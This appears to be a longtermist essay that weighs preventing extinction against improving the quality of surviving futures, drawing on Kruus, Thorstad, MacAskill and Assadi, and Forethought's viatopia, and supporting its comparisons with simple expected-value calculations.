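In *Axiological Cluelessness*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Nicholas Kruus (2025) asks what follows if we can't tell whether the long-run future will be good or bad. He points out that expert predictions about politics and economics become little better than chance within five or ten years. Arguments for reducing extinction risk, however, depend on lives being good on average for at least 100 million years. If we know nothing about the distant future, he argues, we should consider every good future exactly as likely as an equally bad one. The expected value of the long-run future would then be zero, and the only value in preventing extinction would be saving the people who would otherwise be killed.

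Kruus applies this to an earlier estimate of the benefits of spending $250 billion to strengthen health systems around the world, which would lower the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its present level. The estimate counted 10¹⁶ years of future life at stake. Counting only people alive now reduces that to 4 × 10¹¹ years, so each year of life saved costs 25,000 times as much. The best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100. The spending was cheaper than that in five of the estimate's six versions before the change, but in only one afterwards.

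But this result depends on having almost no idea whether the future will be good. When Kruus raised the probability of a good future from 50% to 50.1%, the spending beat the charities again on most versions, because even a small increase matters when 10¹⁶ years of life are at stake. He also found that the increase needed is much larger if few people will ever live.

His threshold of 50.1% assumes that bad futures are as bad as good ones are good. If they are ten times as bad, which is the upper end of the extra weight MacAskill tentatively gives to suffering, the probability of a good future must exceed about 91% for survival to have positive expected value. MacAskill also observes that a world at high risk of catastrophe may be one where groups threaten each other with terrible harm. Preventing extinction in such a world could be bad even if surviving futures are good on average.

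In the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, one reader argued that future people will be so different from us that we should expect the future to be neutral. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep their argument focused, and did not consider such futures very unlikely.

Doubt about whether the future will be good or bad overall weakens the case for improving its quality less than the case for ensuring survival, because we can know that one version of a civilisation would be better than another without knowing whether either would be better than nothing. Kruus quotes an argument by Greaves and MacAskill that if AI will create a lasting civilisation whatever we do, we can try to make it better whether or not it starts out good. But if nobody can predict anything about society in a million years, nobody can tell whether today's reforms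 will improve it, so the reason to work on quality disappears too. Quality work has the advantage only when we can compare two possible futures with each other more confidently than we can compare either with extinction.

### When the danger continues

The two-factor model leaves out danger after this century. Thorstad examines a simple model, due to Ord, in which each century of civilisation has value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the future is worth

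v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only as much as four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises its value to v/r, a gain of v. The gain is the same at any level of risk, because a higher risk also makes humanity likelier to die out soon afterwards. Thorstad concludes that people who think extinction is very likely have less reason than they suppose to think that preventing it is astronomically valuable.

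Thorstad doesn't compare this with improving quality, but his formula makes the comparison easy. Making every century 10% better from now on adds 0.1v(1 − r)/r, which is more than v if r is below 1/11, or about 9%. In the last column of the table, the improvement has a 10% chance of being reversed each century instead of being permanent.

| Risk per century | Value of the future | Removing this century's risk | Permanent 10% improvement | 10% improvement that may be reversed |
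|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | v | 0.4v | 0.29v |
| 10% | 9v | v | 0.9v | 0.47v |
| 5% | 19v | v | 1.9v | 0.66v |
| 1% | 99v | v | 9.9v | 0.91v |
| 0.1% | 999v | v | 99.9v | 0.99v |

The comparison assumes that every century is equally valuable, that the risk never changes, that every catastrophe causes extinction and that the improvement doesn't affect the risk. It also ignores the effort and resources each result would take. Removing a century's risk and permanently improving civilisation by a tenth would both be enormous achievements, and one may be far easier than the other.

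The threshold of 1/11 doesn't depend on what happens in later centuries, as long as the improvement is permanent. Removing this century's risk multiplies the value of the whole future by 1/(1 − r), and the improvement multiplies it by 1.1, whether later centuries are safe or dangerous and whether or not civilisation grows. This is the two-factor model again, with S equal to 1 − r. At a 20% risk, perfect survival multiplies the value by 1.25, which is why it was worth as much as raising Flourishing from 0.1 to 0.125.

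The table favours quality in one respect, because it compares a permanent improvement with a single century of safety. If an institution could cut the risk by a tenth in every century, the gain would be v/(9r). With r at 1%, that is 11.1v, slightly more than the 9.9v from making every century 10% better. Forethought leaves such cases out by assuming that nobody can change the chance of surviving later centuries. MacAskill thinks that including them would strengthen the case for quality, because the work would look more like improving institutions than preventing a particular disaster this century, although the benefit of that work would still come through survival.

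An improvement that fades adds less. Its value, shown in the last column, never exceeds v even if civilisation is almost perfectly safe, because the improvement lasts ten centuries on average. The difference is much larger if humanity is now in a time of perils that will soon end. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. The future is then worth 800v, and removing this century's risk adds 200v. A permanent 10% improvement adds 80v, but one with a 10% chance of reversal each century adds only about 0.8v. Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far. If it does, survival and permanent improvements are worth much more, but an improvement that will be gone within a few thousand years is worth hardly any more.

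## What improving a surviving future would involve

A large possible gain is no reason to act if nobody can bring it about. MacAskill names this problem, tractability, as the strongest objection to his own case. But if Surviving is 0.8 and Flourishing is 0.1, a quality project that closes 1% of the gap between Flourishing and 1 adds as much value as a survival project that closes 36% of the gap between Surviving and 1.

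It is hard to tell, though, whether a project to improve the quality of the future is making progress. People who campaign for a fairer division of the stars may die long before anyone reaches one, whereas people who prepare for pandemics can check how quickly their laboratories detect a new virus. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds MacAskill's arguments surprisingly robust but suggests that many of his measures might not have the effect he wants.

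MacAskill discusses practical measures in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), and *Beyond Existential Risk* lists several more. These measures are meant to work in different ways, so different things could go wrong with them.

| Approach | Example | What must be true for it to help |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the decision | A space treaty that lapses unless states renew it | Later decision-makers choose better than present ones would |
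| Improve the decision | A rule that no country or company controls AGI alone | Several parties choose better together than one would |
| Improve the people and institutions that decide | Moral reflection before anyone settles space | Reflection improves values, and the people who reflect still have power afterwards |

### Postponing a decision

MacAskill and Assadi propose that major treaties, especially those on space resources and the rights of digital beings, should need periodic reauthorisation. States would first agree on the rules when nobody understands either subject well. A treaty might lapse after 25 years unless they renewed it. In that time, scientists might learn which digital minds can suffer, and people harmed by the rules could organise. States would then decide again with more knowledge, and reformers would not need a large majority to remove a bad rule.

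The states that gain most from the first treaty might use the 25 years to become strong enough to dictate the second. Some consequences would also be hard to undo by then, such as the creation of billions of digital beings with votes. And letting a treaty lapse helps only if what follows is better. If whoever arrives first keeps everything once the treaty ends, the strongest state can get its way by threatening not to renew.

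The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 and recognised five states as nuclear powers, had a clause of this kind. It required members to decide after 25 years how long to extend the treaty. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. That may have been the right choice, but it shows that a review can make an arrangement permanent as well as end it.

MacAskill and Assadi also suggest a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there, and international agreements to slow the arrival of AGI, for example by capping the computing power developers may use. By Bostrom's reasoning, the wait itself would lose almost none of the future's value, since 20 years is one fifty-millionth of a billion years. If 20 years of thought would make a surviving future a fifth more valuable, the delay would be worthwhile unless it reduced the chance of survival by more than a sixth.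 But people who are ill now might not want to wait for the cures that AGI could bring. One reader of the Forethought newsletter doubted that there would be enough public will to slow down and ask what should come after superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every field).

MacAskill and Assadi also mention the option of bringing a decision forward, which may sometimes be better. Two equally matched countries might agree to divide space evenly today, while neither knows which of them will be able to reach it. If one has pulled far ahead ten years later, it will have little reason to agree.

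### Spreading control over the decision

A group that wants to fix its own values permanently needs control of whatever will enforce them. MacAskill and Assadi therefore want power spread across the institutions likely to govern AGI, so that no country or company dominates. For example, ten states might run a single AGI project together, each with a veto over changes to the system's goals. Any state that wanted a permanent settlement would then need the consent of the other nine. The result would probably leave room for more than one moral view, and someone with a good moral view would be more likely to take part in the bargaining.

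Vetoes protect bad arrangements as well as good ones, so a mistake in the original goals might be very hard to correct. Spreading control by having each of the ten states build its own AGI would also add risk. If each additional system had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one from all nine additional systems would be about 91%. A 10% improvement in the value of a surviving future would then barely make up for the added danger. A joint project would avoid most of that danger, but rivals would have to trust one another with a very powerful technology.

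### Better decision-makers

Postponing a decision achieves little if the people who eventually make it are no wiser. MacAskill and Assadi want to encourage widespread moral reflection and debate before any lock-in, perhaps with help from AI systems that can produce ethical arguments no human has thought of. They also want responsible, humble and morally motivated people, not ideologues or would-be dictators, to design any institutions that become permanent.

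For reflection to improve the future, people have to examine their values, change them for the better, and keep enough influence to act on them. The last condition may be the hardest to meet. If a country spends ten years debating its values while a rival builds factories and weapons, it may reach excellent conclusions but lack the power to put them into practice. Reflection is therefore more promising when some agreement has already removed the advantage of moving first.

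Beckstead favoured much broader measures. In 2013 he suggested that better education, parenting, science and politics, along with the spread of humanitarian values, could produce many small improvements in the world's trajectory that nobody could predict individually. When a critic asked for examples, he gave freer immigration, the growth of the effective altruism movement, and research into how to do research well. He thought it reasonable to list the largest existential risks and look for ways to reduce each one, but he thought smaller trajectory changes were too numerous and unpredictable for that method.

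Broad reform can do more good than a targeted campaign when it is hard to predict which decisions will matter. Suppose 20 decisions this century will each put 2% of the future's value at stake. A targeted campaign improves one of them by 10% of what is at stake, which adds 0.2% to the future's value. A broad reform improves all 20 by 0.5% of what is at stake in each, which also adds 0.2%. If the campaigners have only a one in four chance of choosing a decision that turns out to matter, their expected gain falls to 0.05%, and the broad reform is four times as good.

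The critic objected that Beckstead had given no figures for the size of these improvements, and that so much money and effort already goes into politics that one more person's contribution would be tiny. Beckstead later conceded that he had no quantitative argument and saw no clear way to make one. Another participant argued that nearly all our influence on the far future must come through how people develop superintelligence. Someone had told him that giving to a malaria charity might, through indirect effects, improve this development more than direct research would. He found the claim implausible, though he admitted that nobody understands such effects well.

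Timing also counts against some broad measures. A child who starts school in 2026 will probably not hold high office before the 2060s. If people make the decisive choices about AGI in the next 20 years, better schools will have very little effect on those choices. Helping current officials and researchers reason better would have an effect sooner. Broad measures look best if lock-in is far off or if nobody can tell which decisions will matter.

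### A stopping place instead of a blueprint

These measures all leave open what kind of society they should lead to. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes a goal that people can pursue without settling that question. Viatopia, which means roughly "by way of this place", is an intermediate stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what such a future would be like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that a good education would keep many careers open.

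The essay contrasts this with two other attitudes. Utopians try to build an ideal society they have designed. Many of past writers' ideal societies now look dreadful, and ours would probably look dreadful to our descendants. "Protopians", a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one at a time, without a grand design. Forethought thinks this is sensible in ordinary times but inadequate when many huge problems arrive at once. For example, someone has to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down so that institutions can catch up, and a list of urgent problems isn't enough to decide which should come first.

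To describe viatopia, Forethought borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls, who called health, freedom of thought and wealth "primary goods" because rational people want them whatever else they want. A society might have primary goods too. Forethought suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, the ability to gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. These would help a society reach almost any destination, including a terrible one, so the essay adds conditions that would help it choose well:

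- many different futures remain possible
- people are able and willing to reflect on their values
- public debate favours better arguments over time
- decision-making helps people get as much as possible of what they value
- these arrangements are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

Forethought calls the list provisional. Some of the conditions conflict, because a society that keeps every option open could choose to abolish free debate, and ruling that out would make the protection of free debate permanent. The comparison with education is also weaker than it looks. We know that school helps teenagers because we have seen how millions of them fared, but nobody has seen a civilisation reach a near-best future from any starting point.

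Still, viatopia could be valuable even if few societies would reach it. If a surviving civilisation is worth 0.6 with viatopia and 0.05 without it, and has a 9% chance of reaching it, Flourishing is about 0.1. Raising that chance from 9% to 10% adds 0.0055 to Flourishing. With Surviving at 0.8, this is worth as much as raising Surviving by 4.4 percentage points.

These figures also bring viatopia close to Bostrom's position. In 2013 he argued that if we are deeply unsure what is valuable, we should preserve and improve humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He took this mainly as a reason to prevent existential catastrophes. In the example, missing viatopia loses more than 90% of the future's value. That is surely a drastic loss, so someone following Bostrom's rule, Maxipok, would also try to reach viatopia. If missing it would lose, say, a third of the value, Maxipok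 would give little guidance, but Forethought would still treat the loss as worth preventing.

### A process for deciding what to do

MacAskill and Ord had earlier promoted the "long reflection", a period in which humanity would first make itself safe from disaster, then take as long as it needed to work out what the best society would be. Forethought now treats it as one form viatopia could take.

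One contributor to the discussion of *Beyond Existential Risk* went further and argued that almost everything depends on having such a process, because a near-best future requires the right answers to so many questions that anyone is unlikely to reach one without a comprehensive effort to answer them. The process might be a long reflection or "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to have AI work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. On this view, most of the value still to be gained depends on whether the process happens and what share of resources people use as it recommends. If there is a 50% chance of a sound process, and people would follow it with 30% of resources, it adds about 0.15 to the expected value of a surviving future.

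Other measures, such as treaties and limits on power, would then be valuable mainly for protecting the process and raising the share of resources governed by it. But the calculation assumes that the process would find the right answer, and people who reflect carefully might still disagree widely or agree on a mistake.

Running several processes would limit that danger. Suppose each has a 40% chance of finding the right answer. If a single process directs all resources, the future is worth either 1 or about 0, with an expected value of 0.4. Ten independent processes that each direct a tenth of the resources have the same expected value, but there is a 99.4% chance that at least one succeeds. The others might then learn from it or trade with it, which could raise the total. But ten processes are harder to organise than one, and they would not be independent if they all consulted the same AI.

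The same contributor has written elsewhere that viatopia is politically feasible because people would support it, but that setting up a comprehensive process directly may not be. That seems right, since people can favour safety, abundance and open debate without promising to abide by the outcome. But for the same reason, a society could reach viatopia and then ignore its best thinkers' conclusions.

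### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Assadi suggest that longtermists should focus on "grand challenges" rather than existential risk alone. They define these as events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. The rights of digital beings, the governance of space and the institutions in place when AGI arrives could all qualify. Existential risks could also qualify, since a decision that raised the chance of survival from 80% to 80.08% would just meet the threshold.

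The threshold applies to all the decisions people might make about an event, not to any one project. If 1,000 equally influential organisations work on a challenge that only just qualifies, each accounts for about a millionth of the future's value. Meeting the threshold also doesn't show which challenges deserve priority. A challenge worth 5% of the future's value may attract so much effort, or be so hard to influence, that another dollar does more good on one worth 0.2%.

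It may also be hard to tell what belongs in the category. The invented campaign's expected gain of 0.12% is above the 0.1% threshold, but that figure assumed a 60% chance that the campaign's effect would be good. If the chance is 58%, the gain is just under 0.1%. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within two percentage points, so the threshold works better as a rough guide to scale than as a test.

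### Could rivals agree on any of this?

Rival powers can agree not to end the world more easily than they can agree on which values to preserve. One reader pointed out that people's ideas of a desirable future differ so much that "making the future go well" is a poor goal to coordinate around. The reader who had said Maxipok was easier to agree on also feared that searching for something better would lead towards a "pivotal act", the AI safety term for a drastic step by which one group settles the world's course without asking everyone else.

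The objection is much stronger against some measures than others. Rivals who disagree about the best values are unlikely to agree on which ones to make permanent, but they might agree to leave the matter open. For example, two countries might each value a permanent settlement on their own terms at 1, one on their rival's terms at 0, and a long period of shared control at 0.6. Each will then prefer to share control only if it thinks its chance of winning is below 60%. Both may put their chances at 70%, in which case neither will share. This is another reason to negotiate early, before either side thinks it is ahead.

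The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is an encouraging precedent for an agreement on claims to distant star systems. Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. The treaty neither recognised these claims nor required anyone to give them up. It bars new claims while it is in force, and it has lasted for more than 60 years. But Antarctica had little economic value in 1959. Distant star systems are worth even less to governments today, so a similar agreement may be possible now but much harder once spacecraft can reach them.

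Maxipok also produces less agreement than it seems to. Everyone may want to avoid extinction, but states still disagree about who should disarm first, who may inspect whom, and whether to accept a strong world government for the sake of safety.

### Steering in the wrong direction

People who try to improve the future may make their own errors permanent. A progressive reformer in 1850 who wanted to make the best values of the day permanent might have chosen both the abolition of slavery and the duty of wives to obey their husbands. Today's reformers cannot be sure that their own values are free of such errors.

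Advocates of viatopia can reply that this is why they avoid blueprints. A mistaken review clause does less harm than a mistaken permanent constitution, because later generations can correct it. But even cautious measures rest on moral judgements. Someone must decide which arguments count as better, which leaders count as humble, and whether digital minds may take part in the debate. The stability that Forethought wants for viatopia could make those decisions hard to change, even if people later found them unjust.

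A reader of the Forethought newsletter suggested "viatopia all the way down", a society that treats every answer about how to live as provisional, even after aeons. This would guard against false certainty, but it might also prevent people from acting on the truth once they found it. On views that require nearly all resources to go to one use, such a civilisation would lose value for ever by holding some back for other possibilities.

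### Finding the better projects

The reader who defended Maxipok as a rule of thumb wanted guidelines for finding better actions before he would give it up, and a proof that better actions exist does not provide them. Suppose the best quality project is worth 10 units and the best survival project is worth 6. If people who look for quality projects usually choose ones worth 1, while people who look for survival projects usually choose ones worth 3, the second group does more good, even though they would never consider the best project.

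MacAskill and Assadi could answer that survival work once had the same problem. Few people knew how to reduce the risk from engineered pandemics or AI until years of work had gone into the question, and improving quality has had far less attention. That is a good reason to fund research into quality projects, but a weaker reason to put large sums into the projects themselves.

The research has begun to turn practical, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness*, published in March 2026. But there seems to be no published trial or cost estimate from 2025 or 2026 for review clauses on space or digital beings, or for organised moral reflection before settlement. So the claim that such measures are tractable enough to compete with survival work rests on argument and analogy.

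Researchers could test some of the early steps now. They could compare treaties that expire with treaties that don't, and see how often governments used a renewal to correct a mistake. They could also bring together people with opposed moral views for several months of structured debate, then check a year later whether anyone's views had changed and whether the group disagreed less.
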